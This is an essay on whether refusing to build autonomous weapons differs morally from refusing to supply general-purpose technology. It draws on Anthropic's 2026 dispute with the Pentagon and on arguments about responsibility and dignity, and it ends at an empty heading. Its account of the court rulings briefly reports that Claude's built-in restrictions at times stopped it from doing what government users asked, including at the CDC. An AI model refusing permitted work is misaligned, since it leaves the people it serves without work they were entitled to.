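# Refusing to build autonomous weapons and refusing to supply general-purpose technology: is there a moral difference?

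## What is the difference between refusing to build a weapon and refusing to supply a technology?

Some companies refuse to make weapons. Others make ordinary products but refuse to sell them to an army, or sell them on the condition that they are not used in certain weapons. Ethical debate about these refusals draws on older work about complicity (blame for helping in a wrong that someone else commits) and about trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. The issue became a public argument in February 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

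Many people who think a firm may refuse to build a weapon would object if a firm kept a vaccine from an army. Both firms would be withholding something useful to soldiers, and both might say they want no part in what the army is about to do. Whether the two refusals differ morally depends partly on what the goods are and how an army uses them.

### Weapons that select their own targets

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who picks the target.

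A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do other things by itself, such as tracking and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and steering itself in the final approach. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes one example, the drones used in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the radio link, identify and prioritize targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact.

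Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can pick out targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." Russia's V2U, which it deployed in February 2025, seems to be one. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area for something to strike, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming cuts off radio control. This capacity is older than the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s.

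The directive also has a category for autonomous weapons whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The 2012 text called these "human-supervised" and the 2023 text calls them "operator-supervised." They are typically used for local defense, when missiles come at a ship or a base too fast or in numbers too large for people to pick targets one by one. The American manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in similar terms, with an operator "on the loop" who watches and can intervene.

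The directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous weapon," the phrase that dominated the Anthropic dispute. The phrase means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human choosing or approving them. Strictly, this includes supervised weapons, because a supervisor can veto an attack but does not have to approve one.

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend partly on how it is used. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each strike. The drone could therefore operate as an autonomous weapon, and it remains semi-autonomous partly because of a choice about procedure. This matters to a supplier because someone else may make that choice years later.

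Target groups raise a similar difficulty. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the definitions do not settle whether a human has selected those targets.

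Nor does the directive ban anything. Michael Horowitz, the official whose office oversaw the rewrite, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a standard that the department has never pinned down. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming materiel skip the review altogether. (Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the rewrite also dropped the word "human" before "operator." Little turns on this, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.)

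A firm that refuses to help with fully autonomous weapons sets a stricter limit than US policy does. A supplier that relies on the Pentagon's directive for reassurance is depending on a document that its customer can rewrite. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, with a deadline in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of a revision that sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

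### General-purpose technology and dual-use goods

A general-purpose technology is a product with very many uses. Examples include electricity, computer chips and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, which write, translate, answer questions and produce software. A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses. A thermal camera is dual-use because it can find a person in a burning house or in a trench, but it is not general-purpose because it has few uses besides detecting heat. Electricity is both, but calling it dual-use tells readers little because almost any human activity can run on it.

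A vaccine is an unusual general-purpose technology because it does the same thing for soldiers and civilians. It has a military use, since soldiers want it too. But a thermal camera can help rescue people in one setting and kill them in another, whereas a vaccine prevents illness in both, and what a healthy soldier does next is a separate matter.

Language models are hard to classify for a different reason. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so a model that summarizes reports at headquarters falls outside it until somebody makes the model part of a weapon. The model may still greatly affect who gets killed. Scale AI has promoted what it calls "agentic warfare," in which AI systems digest incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's scheme. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous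 Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz worried less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. If he is right, a developer that keeps its model out of autonomous weapons prevents one way it could lead to wrongful deaths, but the model could still lead to them, perhaps more often, through commanders who rely on it too much.

### Refusing a product, a customer or a use

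A company refuses a product when it declines to make it for anyone, as a software firm does if it writes no targeting code. It refuses a customer when it won't deal with a particular buyer, as a firm does if it sells its language model to banks and hospitals but not to the army. It refuses a use when it supplies the technology but rules out one application, by contract or by technical means. Anthropic's refusal was of this third kind. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against two uses of its models, and that the rest of the military's work with Claude was not at issue.

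Refusing a customer is in one respect the broadest of these refusals, because the buyer loses the harmless applications along with the objectionable one. An army that cannot buy the model cannot use it to translate or to schedule repairs. Refusing a use restricts the buyer least in theory, but it requires the most of the supplier afterwards. A firm that never writes targeting code has nothing further to check, while one that sells a model for everything except targeting has to know, or trust, what happens to it after delivery.

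Refusing a use can also mean losing the customer. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A buyer who insists on such a term, often called an "all lawful uses" clause, makes the seller choose between dropping its restriction and losing the sale. If the sale falls through, an observer may find it hard to tell whether the buyer or the seller refused.

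### Four cases

In each of the following cases, the buyer is the same army, and the firm sincerely believes, with some reason, that the army will misuse fully autonomous weapons.

> *The targeting system*: The army asks a firm to build software that lets a drone pick out people and vehicles and attack them with no operator involved. The firm would design, train and test the software for that job, and nobody else wants it.

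> *The open sale*: The army wants to buy a language model that the firm already sells to thousands of businesses. It will mostly use the model for paperwork, translation and planning. It may also use the model to develop or run autonomous weapons, which the contract would allow.

> *The restricted sale*: The firm offers the army the same model for everything except fully autonomous weapons.

> *The vaccine*: A disease is spreading where the army operates. The army wants to buy vaccine doses for its troops and for nearby civilians. The firm has the doses and considers refusing to sell them.

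Most readers will probably let the firm turn down the targeting system and will want to stop it from withholding the vaccine. But it is not obvious that one can have both. Consider these claims:

1. The firm may refuse to build the targeting system, because the system would help the army do something the firm believes to be wrong.
2. The vaccine would also help the army do it, since sick soldiers cannot fight, launch drones or maintain them.
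3. If helping the army do wrong is reason enough to refuse one product, it is reason enough to refuse another.
4. The firm may not refuse to supply the vaccine.

Each claim has some plausibility, but they cannot all be true. Anyone who accepts the first and the last has to explain what is wrong with the second or the third.

### Zegart and Henderson

One can also escape by giving up the first claim or the last, and an exchange from the week of the Anthropic dispute includes arguments leaning each way. On February 27, 2026, Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, published an essay called "You Should Have Moral Qualms about Anthropic's Claims." The economist David Henderson (2026), also a Hoover fellow, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, answered her within days in *Should People Be Free To Deal With the Department of War?* The title uses the Trump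 administration's name for the Defense Department.

Zegart, as Henderson quotes her, considers protecting American lives the most essential job of government. She sees a serious ethical question in a company "elected by nobody," with its own normative agenda and with investors and customers around the world, dictating the conditions of that job. In her view, this gives one billionaire an extraordinary say in national defense. She grants that the democratic system often works slowly and poorly, but says this is what democracy in action looks like. She also points out that the Pentagon had said it did not contemplate the uses Anthropic feared. Her concern about unelected power was common, and 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) lists it among three charges that critics brought against the company, but rejects it.

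Henderson answers that Anthropic stated its own limits without dictating anything to the Pentagon, which was free to find another supplier and did so when OpenAI stepped in. Defense contractors are unelected, but so are recruits. A young man who stays out of the Army because he dislikes what it might have him do has a small say in the nation's defense, and few people think he should have qualms about it. Henderson also counts this freedom to refuse as a form of accountability, sometimes a better one than the vote. Lyndon Johnson won in 1964 against an opponent whom people expected to bomb North Vietnam, and then bombed it himself, but a government that cannot find enough volunteers cannot carry out its war.

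The recruit is a good comparison for refusing a customer, but it fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic was willing to supply the military but wanted to exclude one kind of use, and armies don't usually let recruits exclude one kind of mission. Henderson could reply that armies have at times taken conscientious objectors as medics, and that an army can always reject the terms. That seems right, but it makes the permission to refuse a use depend on the buyer being free to walk away and having another supplier to turn to.

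A bigger limitation is that neither argument, as it stands, distinguishes the four cases. The vaccine maker is as unelected as the firm that turns down the targeting system, so if being unelected disqualifies a company from setting conditions on national defense, it seems to disqualify both. However, nothing Henderson quotes has Zegart saying that a firm must build whatever weapon the Pentagon orders. Henderson's appeal to freedom of choice also covers both firms. He says that we should celebrate people's freedom to make choices we would not make ourselves, which would presumably include the vaccine maker's. He might accept this and add that a choice can be within one's rights and still be rotten. But then the interesting question is whether the firm acts well, which his argument doesn't address.

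### Where a difference could lie

That leaves the second and third claims. One can argue against the second that the vaccine does not help in the relevant way. The firm that builds the targeting system designs it for the act the firm objects to, while many decisions by other people separate a vaccination from a wrongful killing. On this view, the two cases differ in what supplying would contribute to the wrong.

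One can answer the third by granting that the vaccine helps the army but arguing that refusing to supply it does too much harm. Without the vaccine, people fall ill and some die, including civilians who have no part in the army's plans, whereas an army without the targeting system still has its existing weapons. On this view, the difference lies in the consequences of refusing and need not depend on how far the firm is from the killing.

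Both answers give the expected verdicts on the targeting system and the vaccine, so those cases cannot decide between them. The open sale can. A language model sold for general work is a long way from any particular killing, and if distance is what counts, it belongs with the vaccine and the firm has little ground for refusing. If what counts is the harm of going without, the model looks more like the targeting system, since few people die because a headquarters has to translate its own documents. (This could change as armies come to depend on such models to keep their soldiers alive.)

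The restricted sale further complicates the comparison because it has no real equivalent for vaccines. A developer can try to supply a model for logistics but not for targeting, whereas a vaccine maker cannot protect a soldier from disease while he is on guard duty but not while he is launching a drone. Short of not making the vaccine, it can only refuse the customer, which denies the vaccine to every soldier and civilian who would have received a dose. Likening Anthropic's position to withholding a vaccine therefore equates refusing a use with refusing a customer. Some of the horror at the vaccine case may come from how many people the refusal affects and have little to do with medicine.

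## What did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon in 2026?

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began, and it wanted to remain one. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The ruling draws mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

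### The contract and the demand

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude model for national security customers. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

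The two exclusions were promises by the customer. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means to enforce the terms or switch off a model it had delivered. Claude's training could still lead it to decline some requests, which became important in court.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two old exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. By then, Hegseth's January order had required every AI vendor to accept the clause.

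Press reports summarized by the Congressional Research Service give another origin for the demand, saying that Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude and officials began to fear that the company would object to some operations. Reports also say that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If Anthropic was asking about that raid, the question cannot have started the dispute, because the demand came months earlier, but it may well have made the dispute worse. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software vendor. The district court found no evidence showing whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's competence. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

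When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

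### Amodei's statement of February 26

Amodei publicly refused two days later. Much of his statement for Anthropic reads like a bid to keep the contract. He listed the work Claude was already doing for the military, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He then defended the two exceptions on grounds quite different from each other.

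He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but he considered partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. He said even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." He objected to supplying Claude for them because, he said, today's leading AI models are "simply not reliable enough" and using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot match the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

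Anthropic refused to let the military put present-day Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but it offered to help with research that might one day remove its objection. This is the restricted sale, one of the four cases in the previous section. A firm that takes this position might later agree to build the targeting system.

Amodei's reason resembles that of an engineer who will not certify a bridge for trucks. She has nothing against trucks, and she will sign once somebody has strengthened the bridge. A person who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to decide whom to kill could not make Amodei's offer, because better accuracy would not meet that objection. (His point about oversight is a partial exception. A weapon could become very accurate and still lack the guardrails he wanted.)

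Amodei also gave reliability as the reason in private, which suggests it was not just a polite cover for a moral objection. In an email to the Pentagon on January 15, he traced the proposed limits to Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and said he had no wish to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic did use moral language too. It said in the litigation that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values," and Amodei wrote that the company could not agree "in good conscience." But this language is compatible with a concern about reliability, because a person can object on grounds of conscience to selling an unsafe product as well as to killing by machine.

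The exact scope of the exception is unclear. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely." Supervised weapons count as fully autonomous under the definition in the previous section, but they do not quite fit his description. The wording of the older contract phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare," is no clearer. Anthropic may therefore have refused somewhat less than the broader definition would suggest.

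### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits at all. It said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any other leading model into an autonomous weapon. Hegseth nonetheless demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

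Michael had a more practical complaint. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An official would understandably not want to make that call during a missile attack. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage terms, and offering exceptions softens those terms. But someone at Anthropic would still have had to grant the exceptions.

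The Pentagon could disclaim a use and still insist on permission for it without contradicting itself. A tenant with no plans to buy a piano may refuse a lease that bans pianos, because he doesn't think his landlord should decide such things. But Anthropic could reasonably give the disclaimer little weight, because the Pentagon's intentions can change with the next war or the next secretary, and the clause would already have allowed the use.

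### Dorf's puzzle

The Pentagon's answer still leaves it odd that anyone fought so hard over the wording. Michael Dorf, a constitutional lawyer at Cornell, set out the difficulty in Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*. In outline:

1. Anthropic wanted exceptions to a contract that would allow any lawful purpose.
2. Mass surveillance is unlawful. Autonomous weapons, under current conditions, would do so little to spare civilians that using them would likely violate international law.
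3. The word "lawful" therefore arguably rules out both uses already.
4. Why, then, did Anthropic think it needed the exceptions?

Dorf argues that Anthropic was right not to trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly and obey it. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the customer's lawyers decide what is lawful, and a supplier that cannot see how its product is used can rarely challenge them. An explicit exception at least lets the supplier complain of a breach without first winning a dispute about international law.

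That seems right, but the second step is also weaker than it looks. Amodei himself denied part of it in his statement. He said the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought this kind of mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapons, and Dorf accepts that they could be legal in some circumstances. He argues that they would be unlawful now because they would perform so badly. As the technology improves, or as officials persuade themselves that it has, more uses will count as lawful. An explicit exception would still rule them out, unless Anthropic chose to give it up.

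Dorf also infers that Trump and Hegseth want to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons because they refused to compromise. This doesn't follow, since officials who reject all vendor limits on principle would have refused just as firmly even if they never meant to use AI in these ways. The puzzle applies to them as much as to Anthropic, because a buyer with no interest in two unlawful uses loses nothing by agreeing to rule them out. Neither side seems to have wanted to depend on the other's judgment.

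### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban because a designation can cover only work done for the Pentagon.

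A supply chain risk here is the danger that someone will sabotage or subvert the government's information systems through the products it buys. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, under two statutes. In a four-page memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The next morning he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract to say they were "very close."

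### The rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under one of the statutes go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The judges had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that has refused, and none of the rulings since then addresses whether Anthropic was right to refuse. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere.

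On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the orders of February 27 and the designation under the first statute, but she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the second statute. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, and left the merits for later. The judges were not sure how much money Anthropic stood to lose, and they quoted Amodei telling his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. The order left Lin's injunction in place because it concerned a separate designation, and the government never sought an emergency stay of the injunction. The Congressional Research Service wrote incorrectly that the order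 undid it.

Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in her final judgment on August 27. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had turned on the company because it criticized them publicly, noting that the usage limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised it. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it. She also held that the company did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk of sabotage by "an adversary."

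On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person." Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave these reasons for finding a risk:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and on more than one occasion these had stopped it from doing what government users asked.
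- The argument over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of military operations failing because models shut down, as Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

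The first of those reasons concerns Claude's training, which would have stayed the same if Anthropic had struck both exceptions from the contract, so it has less to do with the exceptions than it may appear. One refusal that the government stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Such episodes are a good reason to test a model before relying on it in combat, but a weaker reason to demand an "all lawful uses" clause. The argument over the overseas operation bears more directly on the contract, since it was about what the terms allowed.

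Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk." The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition, but that was the majority's view, so the sentence presumably omits a "not." If the company falls outside the definition, the act gives the Pentagon no power to exclude it, however sincere the Pentagon's distrust. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority's reading. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different set of threats.

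On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, even though Lin has struck down the parallel designation.

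## What is morally distinctive about a weapon that selects its own targets?

A firm that turns down the targeting system has to decide what is wrong with a fully autonomous weapon, which none of the judges had to do, because armies already kill lawfully with shells and missiles. A drone that picks its own target may hit the same soldier a gunner would have hit. Unless something makes the drone worse, the firm has no more reason to refuse it than to refuse artillery.

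Critics of autonomous weapons have mainly argued that they will kill the wrong people, that nobody will be answerable for the deaths, that killing by machine violates human dignity, and that a government armed with them no longer needs soldiers who might refuse. Some of these objections would fail if the machines became good enough, and a firm that refuses to build them for one of those reasons should expect to change its mind.

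### Telling soldiers from civilians

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. They also forbid attacks likely to do civilians excessive harm compared with the military gain. If machines break these rules more often than soldiers do, an army that relies on them will kill people it should have spared. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) separates the question of whether machines can select targets lawfully from the question of whether they should select targets at all.

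Heyns proposes something like a Turing test, in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether people or machines chose the targets. Machines need not be perfect to pass, since soldiers make many mistakes. He would still hold machines to a higher standard than the average soldier, much as we expect more of airlines than of drivers.

He doubts that they can meet it in most wars. A man with a gun may be a fighter, a policeman or a hunter, and often only his behavior shows which. Weighing civilian harm against military gain is harder still, because a target's military value can change within days. A vital bridge may have no value after the enemy has crossed it. The law leaves the weighing to the good faith and common sense of a reasonable commander.

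The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more hopeful. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) describes Arkin's proposal, in which engineers would translate the laws of war and a mission's orders into programming rules, and an "ethical governor" would block any action the rules prohibit. Arkin adds that a machine can be sacrificed where nobody would expect a person to give up their life. In Heyns's example, a frightened soldier who meets a stranger may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone fires at it. Robots also don't get tired or take revenge. Heyns, who opposes fully autonomous weapons, calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low," which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

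Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a campaign group against such weapons, replies that the laws of war are not rules one can program. For instance, a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm in one causal step, and is meant to help one side against the other. To apply this test, someone has to understand what people intend and what the situation means.

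This was a good objection to the hand-written rules of 2012, but it is weaker now and no longer looks permanent. Asaro thought that no known system could weigh contradictory readings of a legal case and learn from them. Language models now do a fair amount of this, without anyone first turning the law into code. It is unclear whether a model could do it from a drone's camera at dusk, against an enemy trying to fool it.

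There is little battlefield evidence about how often these weapons hit the wrong target. Reports about Russia's V2U drone suggest that armies have begun to field them, and activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in conflict zones in a few instances, but not widely. Even a good record could be misleading. Heyns points out that a weapon released where there are no civilians will easily comply with the law, because the person who chose the place has already ruled out civilian targets. A drone that spends a year hitting trucks behind a trench line has barely been tested on whether it can tell civilians from military targets.

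The known weaknesses of AI give reason for caution. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, notes that machine learning systems can misidentify objects, pick up biases from their training data and behave unpredictably in complex surroundings. Soldiers do all of these things too, so these weaknesses alone don't show whether machines would do better or worse. Amodei's judgment that current models are not reliable enough carries some weight, since he knows the product and had a contract to lose by saying so. But he gave no figures, and he was speaking about the models of February 2026.

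### The responsibility gap

Suppose that a machine does kill the wrong people. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge here. His argument goes roughly as follows:

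1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot answer for these deaths. They may have warned the buyer of the risk, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influenced the machine without determining what it did.
4. The machine cannot, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish, and nothing counts as punishment unless it can make its object suffer.
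5. Nobody can answer for these deaths, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone takes responsibility for killing him, and that an army that fails to do this treats him like vermin. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander does not control him but not mature enough to be blamed himself.

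The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible, just as she is for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon this way, when its whole advantage is supposed to be that it chooses its own targets. But the reply does not depend on the artillery analogy. Reason's *Killer Robots*, an article that shares Sparrow's title, reports the legal scholar Duncan Hollis's argument that states and their leaders are supposed to answer for war crimes by the forces they command. Hollis sees no reason why they could not answer in the same way for the robots they deploy. Peter Margulies, a law professor, argues similarly about commanders.

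This seems right but incomplete. Suppose the commander tested the aircraft thoroughly and had every reason to trust it, and it bombed the column anyway. Blaming her would mean blaming her for bad luck, but if we don't blame her, there is nobody left to blame. With a human pilot, we could at least blame the pilot.

Sparrow accepts that war involves accidents for which nobody is to blame, and he objects only to weapons that typically leave us in this position. But if an autonomous aircraft often bombs surrendering troops, its commander will soon know that it does, and she is to blame for sending it out again. If it almost never does, the deaths look much more like the accidents he accepts. There are therefore probably fewer troubling cases in which nobody is to blame than he suggests. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, goes further. It denies that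 these weapons are morally problematic in principle and argues that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent.

Better machines would not obviously close whatever responsibility gap remains. In 2007 Sparrow thought existing weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that the problem would grow as machines became more independent. A drone that identifies a tank by matching its outline barely raises the problem. A drone steered by a language model would raise it more, because even the model's developer cannot fully predict what the model will do. The gap would close if machines became persons whom we could punish, but Sparrow says we would then have to mourn them as we mourn soldiers, and there would be little point in sending them in place of humans.

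Human approval does not entirely solve the problem either. Sparrow describes a pilot who fires at an icon because software has marked it as hostile, so the pilot's decision rests on a machine's judgment. Decisions at headquarters could likewise rest on a language model's ranking of targets. IHRB mentions reports that the US military used Claude in some form during the war with Iran, and warns that a system used for intelligence analysis can become part of the chain that leads to a strike. If the responsibility gap is a good reason to refuse fully autonomous weapons, it is also some reason to worry about uses that Anthropic allows.

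### The dignity argument

Heyns and Asaro think that something would be wrong even with a machine that never made a mistake:

1. It is permissible to kill a person in war only if some human being has considered whether to take that person's life.
2. When a fully autonomous weapon kills, no human being has considered this.
3. Such a killing is therefore wrong, even if the target is lawful and the aim is perfect.

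Asaro describes this as a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, and compares it with the right to a fair trial. A defendant is entitled to have people hear and judge his case, and a computer would not satisfy that right no matter how accurate its verdicts were. Human Rights Watch similarly objects to algorithms that reduce people to data points.

Heyns says that full autonomy should stay forbidden even if it clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. Suppose that soldiers clearing a town would kill thirty civilians by mistake and that machines would kill ten. Heyns seems committed to sending the soldiers. One could object that this does not protect the dignity of the twenty additional civilians who would die. But we accept some prohibitions of this kind; most people think an army may not torture a prisoner's children to make him talk, even if it would save more people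 than it harmed.

The choice between thirty deaths and ten assumes that the machines would fight the same war, which is open to doubt. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that the case for more humane killing machines too often rests on an idealized picture, and that these weapons dehumanize the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because killing becomes an authorized routine. An army that finds killing easier may do more of it, and the choice would then be misleading.

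A more awkward problem for the dignity argument is that accepted weapons seem to fail its test too. A gunner who shells a wood does not consider each man in it. Heyns himself notes that the laws of war let commanders attack people as members of a category, without identifying individuals. Sparrow (2016) returned to the subject in *Robots and respect*, objecting that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for enemy soldiers. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons but agrees that other weapons also compromise dignity, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

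Asaro could answer that the gunner decided to shell that wood at that moment, knowing roughly who was in it. But a commander who sends a drone to search a field for ten minutes makes a very similar decision. The difference is greater if the drone hunts people across a city for a week. The strength of the dignity argument therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and it is greatest when the human decision comes long before the death and specifies little about it. The argument doesn't apply to a weapon that only shoots down missiles, since nobody's dignity is at stake.

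Asaro's objection also applies to some weapons that have an operator, because he requires not only that a person decide but that the person have time, training and enough information. A tired recruit who presses a button to approve each name on a list may, he says, be no better than an automaton.

### Soldiers who can refuse

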